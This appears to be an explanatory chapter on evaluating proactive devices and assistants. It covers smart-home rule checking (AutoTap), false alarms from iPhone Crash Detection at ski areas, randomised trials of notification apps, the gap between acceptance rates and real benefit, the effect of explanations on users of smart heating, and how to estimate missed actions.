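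A user who wants the window never to be open while it rains might write the rule "if it begins to rain, close the window". AutoTap checks the rule by modeling every combination of weather and window position, and every event that leads from one combination to another. Only rain with an open window violates the user's goal, so AutoTap looks for each event that could lead there from an allowed combination.

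| Before | Event | Does the user's rule deal with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, window open | It starts to rain | Yes |
| Raining, window closed | Someone or something opens the window | No |

AutoTap writes a new rule for each event that the existing rules don't cover. The event becomes the trigger, the combination before it becomes the condition, and the action is something a device can do to end the forbidden combination. No device can stop the rain, so the new rule is "if the window opens while it is raining, close the window". The window will still be open for a moment before the rule closes it.

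Sometimes an existing rule causes the problem, such as one that opens the window when the room is stuffy. AutoTap then narrows that rule so it no longer runs in the rain, which is better than having one rule open the window and another close it. AutoTap also preserves all behavior that the property allows. Keeping the window shut all year would satisfy the property, but it would prevent people from airing the room on a sunny day.

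Zhang and colleagues asked 71 owners of smart devices to each give ten properties they wanted, and nearly all the properties fitted seven templates. In a second study, 78 people tried to express various behaviors using either ordinary rules or these templates. One task was to stop a robot vacuum from getting stuck on a drawstring that lay on the floor whenever the curtains were open. This takes two rules, one for when the vacuum starts and one for when the curtains open, and fewer than 5% of the people writing rules included both. The templates required only one property, and more than 55% of the people using them got it right.

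People answered correctly more often with the templates in all 14 tasks, although the difference was statistically significant in only five. The researchers had based the tasks on properties from their first study, which probably favored the templates. People's correct answers yielded 158 sets of properties, and AutoTap found working rules for 157. The exception required an oven door to close and lock at the same instant.

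Some participants chose the wrong template for the vacuum and said that open curtains and a running vacuum should "always occur together". AutoTap can guarantee a property even when it is mistaken, so the vacuum would then start whenever someone opened the curtains.

The guarantee also covers only the model. If a leaf is blocking the rain sensor, the rules will work exactly as proved and the floor will still get wet. The new rule about rain would also close the skylight even if the owner had just opened it to let out smoke from burnt toast. Zhang and colleagues had asked people for statements that should hold "at all times, with only occasional exceptions, if any", but G allows no exceptions. An owner can add an exception for smoke, but only if they foresee the need for it.

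### Why most alarms can be false

If a device reports probabilities, testers can check its calibration. They take all the occasions when it reported a probability of about 60%, see whether the condition was present on about 60% of them, and repeat this for other probabilities.

A calibrated device can still be useless. One that gave every hour the year's average probability of rain would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to close a window. A device can also be calibrated overall but wrong in every place where people use it. Suppose a watch reports a 60% chance of a car crash 1,000 times, 800 of them on roads and 200 on ski slopes. If there was a crash in 600 of the road cases and none of the slope cases, the overall rate is 60%, but the rate is 75% on roads and zero on the slopes.

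The base rate matters most when the device is looking for something rare. In another invented example, people who wear a watch have one severe crash per million hours of wear. The watch detects 95% of these crashes and raises one false alarm per 100,000 hours. Over 100 million hours there are 100 crashes, so it raises 95 real alarms and 1,000 false ones:

Share of alarms that are real = 95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

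Detecting every crash would barely change this figure, but halving the false alarms would raise it to about 16%.

Someone who wears the watch 16 hours a day would have a false alarm about once every 17 years, and would reasonably call it reliable. Emergency dispatchers, however, would find that more than nine out of ten of its calls were wrong. By the expected-utility rule, the calls are still worth making if getting help to a crash victim is more than about 10.5 times as valuable as a false call is harmful, which seems likely. But the benefit goes to the watch's owner, while the harm falls on dispatchers and other people waiting for an ambulance.

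### Crash Detection on the ski slopes

Apple added Crash Detection to the iPhone 14 and its new watches in 2022. The software combines data from motion sensors, GPS, a barometer and the microphone to detect a severe car crash. It then sounds an alarm and calls the emergency services unless the owner cancels in time. Like a smoke alarm, it doesn't estimate what a particular person wants, so it falls outside the definition of unprompted action. But its detection has had an unusually public test, because any false alarm the owner doesn't cancel reaches a call centre that keeps records.

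In an early sign of trouble, an Ohio county's emergency centre received 12 calls from the iPhones of people riding a roller coaster at a local amusement park between September 18 and October 9, 2022, according to University of Cincinnati's *WCPO* (2022). Jess Kropczynski, who teaches information technology at the university, said the crash-detection feature was "doing its job" by reporting what it was set to find. The software was following its rules, but it detected roller coaster rides as well as crashes.

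Skiers were a bigger problem. Over one weekend in December 2022, the emergency centre in Summit County, Colorado, got 71 automated calls from the county's four ski areas. None involved an emergency, according to KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023). Nearby Grand County was getting 20 to 30 such calls a day. Eastman's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams* gives Summit County's monthly totals as 111 in November, 338 in December and 524 in January. Many of these were false alarms, but Eastman doesn't give the exact share.

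Other ski regions reported the same thing. The sheriff of Cook County, Minnesota, counted 155 false calls after December 1, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*. *This iPhone feature caused nearly 300 false emergency calls* (Mendoza, 2023) reports that fire departments in Japan's Nagano Prefecture counted 276 false alarms from skiers between September and early January. One of those departments received 919 emergency calls between December 16 and January 23, of which 134 were false, mostly because of Crash Detection, according to AppleInsider's *iPhone 14 Crash Detection false positives are now a problem in Japan*. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency issued a national warning on January 20, noting that some phones came with such a feature switched on.

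The countdown, which KUNC describes as lasting 20 seconds with a loud alarm, was supposed to catch these mistakes. Its designers could reasonably expect that a driver who ignored the alarm was badly hurt, but a skier may not notice it because the phone is often inside a jacket. The Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *Report on the State of 9-1-1 Services in Colorado, 2022-2023* (2023) also cites layers of clothing as a cause, and says that a similar Android feature was causing unnecessary calls.

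If nobody cancelled, a recorded voice told the dispatcher that the owner "was in a severe car crash" and wasn't responding. The recording presented a guess as a fact. Reporting a sudden stop on a ski slope would have been more accurate and more useful.

False alarms can also lead people to miss real emergencies. Trina Dummer, who ran the Summit County centre, told Eastman that the calls were desensitising her staff a little. In Grand County, dispatchers often judged from the call itself that there was no emergency, and didn't call back. This saves time, but a skier with a broken leg may not get a call back if their call sounds like the false alarms.

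Apple responded with software updates. Apple's *About iOS 16 Updates* lists "Crash Detection optimisations" in four releases, from 16.1.2 to 16.4, and *About iOS 17 Updates* lists more for the iPhone 14 and 15. Neither describes the changes. Apple also sent four people to watch the Summit County dispatchers for a day, according to MacRumors' *Apple responds to false crash detection report* (2023). Apple said the first update was meant to reduce false calls and that the feature had already helped save several lives.

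The published figures make it hard to tell whether the updates worked. Summit County's sheriff told KUNC, "we have not seen our numbers change". The county's totals kept rising after the first update, but more people ski in January than in November, and more of them may have owned the new phones by then. A fair test would compare false calls per hour of skiing on phones with and without the update. Apple may have those figures, but a county call centre can't collect them.

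The feature does detect real crashes. In June 2026, firefighters in Oregon rescued a driver trapped on a steep embankment after the driver's watch called for help, according to KLCC's *Smartwatch crash detection leads to rescue on steep embankment in South Eugene* (2026). Near Vail, two people's iPhones called for help at the same moment because their owners had been in the same car crash. Both calls were justified, although the second probably added little.

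### Deciding by chance when to act

Even if a device always detects what it is meant to detect, its actions may not help people. Suppose a phone suggests a walk at lunchtime, and its owner takes 400 steps in the next half hour, compared with 250 in a typical half hour. The suggestion may have had no effect, because people walk more at lunchtime anyway.

A *micro-randomised trial* removes this problem by leaving the choice to chance. Researchers define *decision points*, moments when the device could act. At each one, the software decides at random whether to act, and then measures what the person does soon afterwards. The same person goes through this many times, so researchers can compare her lunchtimes with a suggestion and her lunchtimes without one. If the chance of acting is always the same, the basic calculation is simple:

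Effect of acting = average result when the device acted − average result when it didn't

Klasnja, Smith and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, a trial of a phone app called HeartSteps. For six weeks, 44 adults could receive suggestions up to five times a day, at times they had chosen, which gives up to 9,240 decision points. At each point, the app chose at random whether to send nothing, suggest a walk or suggest a short break from sitting. The researchers then counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes.

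| | Extra steps in 30 minutes | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Any suggestion, six-week average | 35 | 14% |
| Any suggestion, at the start | 167 | 66% |
| Walking suggestion, six-week average | 59 | 24% |
| Walking suggestion, at the start | 271 | 107% |

The overall 14% increase narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, while the other three results met it. Suggestions to take a break from sitting had no detectable effect on step counts, though standing up to stretch adds few steps.

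The decline is the most useful finding for anyone designing a device that takes the initiative. A test lasting a few days would have made HeartSteps look far more effective than it was over six weeks. Most of the experiments on proactive assistants for programmers and writers lasted an hour or a week, so their results could fade too. And 59 steps is only about half a minute of walking. Whether that is worth an interruption depends on the person, and a step counter doesn't measure annoyance.

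Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023), in *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, tested Drink Less, an app for people in the UK who want to cut down on alcohol. At eight each evening for 30 days, each of 350 new users had a 30% chance of getting the standard reminder to fill in a drinking diary, a 30% chance of getting a newly written message and a 40% chance of getting nothing. People were 3.5 times as likely to open the app in the next hour if they got a message. The new messages worked about as well as the old one, and the effect didn't fade significantly.

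This looks like a better result than that of HeartSteps, but the two trials measured different things. The HeartSteps trial measured walking, which the app was meant to encourage, while the Drink Less trial measured whether people opened the app, which they could do without drinking less.

Comparing one evening with another also can't detect annoyance that builds up slowly, because the same person gets messages on some evenings and carries the annoyance into the others. Bell and colleagues therefore included two other groups, 98 people who got no reminders and 121 who got one every day, and found no significant difference in how soon people stopped using the app. This is mildly reassuring about one message a day, but it is little evidence about an assistant that speaks up 20 times a day.

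A company could test an always-on assistant in much the same way. The assistant would withhold one in ten of its offers of help, chosen at random, and the company would compare what happened with and without the offer. This would be reasonable for calendar suggestions, as long as users had agreed to take part. It would be indefensible for a smoke alarm, and nearly useless for events as rare as car crashes.

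### When acceptance rises and benefit falls

Counting how often people accept a device's offers is much easier. Companies already have this figure, and it is somewhat useful, since an assistant is clearly doing something wrong if people dismiss every offer it makes. But people also accept help that makes no difference to them.

Suppose a company trains its assistant to get more of its suggestions accepted. The assistant learns to suggest things people are about to do anyway, such as replying to an email they have just opened. Suppose also that a suggestion is worth 1 unit if it changes what the user does, and that every suggestion loses 0.1 units for the attention it takes.

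| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 100 | 100 |
| Accepted | 40 | 70 |
| Of those, things the user would have done anyway | 10 | 60 |
| Suggestions that made a difference | 30 | 10 |
| Benefit minus attention cost | 20 | 0 |

An assistant's acceptance rate can rise while its suggestions become less useful. For example, people might accept 70% of a new assistant's suggestions, up from 40% with the old one. A randomised test that withheld some suggestions might show that people do what the new assistant would have suggested 60% of the time anyway, but only 10% of the time with the old one. The new assistant's suggestions would then make people only 10 percentage points more likely to do what it suggests, compared with 30 for the old one.

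An assistant can also raise its acceptance rate by making only the safest suggestions, but users will then miss the unexpected ones they would have valued most. A bigger "accept" button raises the rate too. People with approval fatigue accept nearly anything without reading it, so their acceptance rate may be the highest.

A falling acceptance rate is still a reasonable warning sign, and acceptance is a good measure where accepting takes some effort, as when a writer reads a suggestion and rewrites a paragraph because of it. Asking people a day later whether the help was useful would catch some of the suggestions they regretted accepting. But they can't easily tell what they would have done without the help, which the randomised test measures.

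### What users can check for themselves

People who live with a device don't have a control group, but they know things researchers don't, such as why they wanted a lamp on. To use that knowledge, they need *intelligibility*, meaning they can tell what the device sensed, what it inferred and why it acted. Many owners of Nest thermostats couldn't tell these things.

In *Intelligibility and Accountability*, Bellotti and Edwards (2001) argued that sensors can't capture some of the most important facts about a situation, especially what people intend, so a device that acts on its inferences will keep making mistakes that only people can correct. It should therefore show its users what information it has, how it got that information and what it is doing with it. They also proposed giving users more control when there is more doubt about what they want. If there is only slight doubt, the device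 can act but must offer a good way to correct it. If there is serious doubt, it should ask for confirmation, and if it has no real basis for a guess, it should just present the choices.

This resembles Horvitz's two thresholds, but Bellotti and Edwards had a different reason for it. They wanted people to stay answerable for what their devices do, which requires knowing what the devices are doing. Their argument is persuasive, but they based it on reasoning and examples and did not test whether explanations help.

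In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) showed more than 200 people examples of a system making decisions, gave them different kinds of explanation and then tested how well they understood the system. "Why" explanations give the reasons for what the system did, for instance that the heating came on because someone usually gets home at six. "Why not" explanations give the reasons it didn't do something else.

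People who got "why" explanations understood the system better and trusted it more. Those who got "why not" explanations understood it less well but still did adequately on the tasks. This is good evidence that a short explanation can teach people how a simple system works. However, the participants had nothing at stake and didn't have to notice a mistake in their own home before wondering about its cause.

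Explanations can also make people think less of a device that is working well. Lim and Dey (2011), in *Investigating Intelligibility for Uncertain Context-Aware Applications*, found that explanations improved people's impressions of highly certain applications but harmed their impressions of applications that behaved appropriately while showing low certainty. A company that wants satisfied customers therefore has a reason to hide a device's uncertainty, even though users need to see it to know when to check the device.

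Smart heating is a harder test because the system may have good reasons for doing something that looks wrong. In *An exploratory study to design constrained engagement in smart heating systems* (Skrebe and Stumpf, 2017), 14 people imagined five such situations. In one, they woke at five in the morning in a warm room with the heat pump humming. The explanation was that the house took two hours to reach its scheduled morning temperature. In another, the heating went off because electricity demand was high, and the explanation included a warning that they would lose a £5 rebate if they overrode the system three times in a month.

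Stumpf, Skrebe and colleagues (2018) report in *Explaining smart heating systems to discourage fiddling with optimized behavior* that participants intervened when they were uncomfortable or the system did something unexpected, and that a suitable explanation could dissuade them. The researchers then tested explanations on 60 people in simulated situations, giving one group no explanation, one text, one graphs and one both.

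Explanations, especially text, helped people describe the system more accurately. But people who got them didn't feel they understood it significantly better, and didn't trust it more. People who thought they understood the system better tended to trust it more. With only 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on trust. Even so, it suggests that neither trust nor a feeling of understanding is good evidence that someone could notice the system's mistakes.

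Stumpf and colleagues wanted these explanations to stop people from "fiddling" with a system that was already balancing comfort and cost. That makes sense when someone turns the thermostat up to 30 degrees in the mistaken belief that the room will warm up faster. But when a person turns up the heating because she is cold, that is evidence that the system got it wrong. If she leaves the heating alone because of an explanation, the system will record the evening as a success. A good explanation should make justified corrections easier and mistaken ones rarer, but counting how often people intervene doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of correction.

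Stumpf and colleagues had not yet run their planned trial in real homes when they published these results. Alan, Shann and colleagues had already tested three smart thermostat designs in 30 British homes for a month (*It Is Too Hot*, 2016). The thermostats adjusted the heating to suit people's preferences and changing electricity prices. People understood and used them differently, but generally managed to respond to prices while staying comfortable. So a household can get reasonable results from a thermostat even if its members have different or mistaken ideas of how it works. Mistaken ideas may cause trouble only when something unusual happens and they lead people to the wrong fix.

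### How anyone notices a miss

Explanations usually accompany something the device did, and a user can ask "why not?" only after realising that it could have helped.

A device can reveal some of its misses by listing the occasions when it nearly acted. LookOut's red check mark did something similar by showing users when it would have stepped in. A weekly list of the ten times the device came closest to acting would take a minute to read, and an owner who wished it had acted on six of them would have good reason to lower its threshold. But the list can't include misses that the device never came close to recognising. If a hearing aid's owner wanted it to reduce background noise in restaurants, but the device treated restaurants as quiet rooms, those visits wouldn't appear on the list.

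To find the times a device should have acted but didn't, a tester needs to check a random sample of the moments when it stayed silent. Suppose that in a month an assistant acts 150 times, and its user welcomes 135 of those actions, a precision of 90%. It also stays silent at 10,000 moments when it could have acted. Each evening the user reviews a few of these moments, chosen at random, and says whether she would have welcomed help. After reviewing 200, she has said yes to six, or 3%.

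Estimated misses = 3% of 10,000 = 300

Estimated recall = 135 / (135 + 300) ≈ 31%

An assistant that seemed to be right nine times out of ten was probably missing more than two-thirds of the occasions when it could have helped. The estimate is rough, because with only six positive answers the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 140 to 640. It also relies on the user remembering what she wanted at 11:20 that morning. Still, asking seven questions an evening for a month would be enough to show that the assistant made too few suggestions. Counting accepted suggestions could not show this.

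Randomly sampling quiet hours won't work for severe car crashes, because the sample would almost never include one. Testers need an independent record, such as police reports of crashes in which someone had a suitable phone or watch with crash detection switched on. They could count how many of those devices called for help. The emergency centres that counted false alarms in the winter of 2022–23 couldn't have counted missed crashes from their own logs of automated calls, because a phone that fails to detect a crash doesn't call them.
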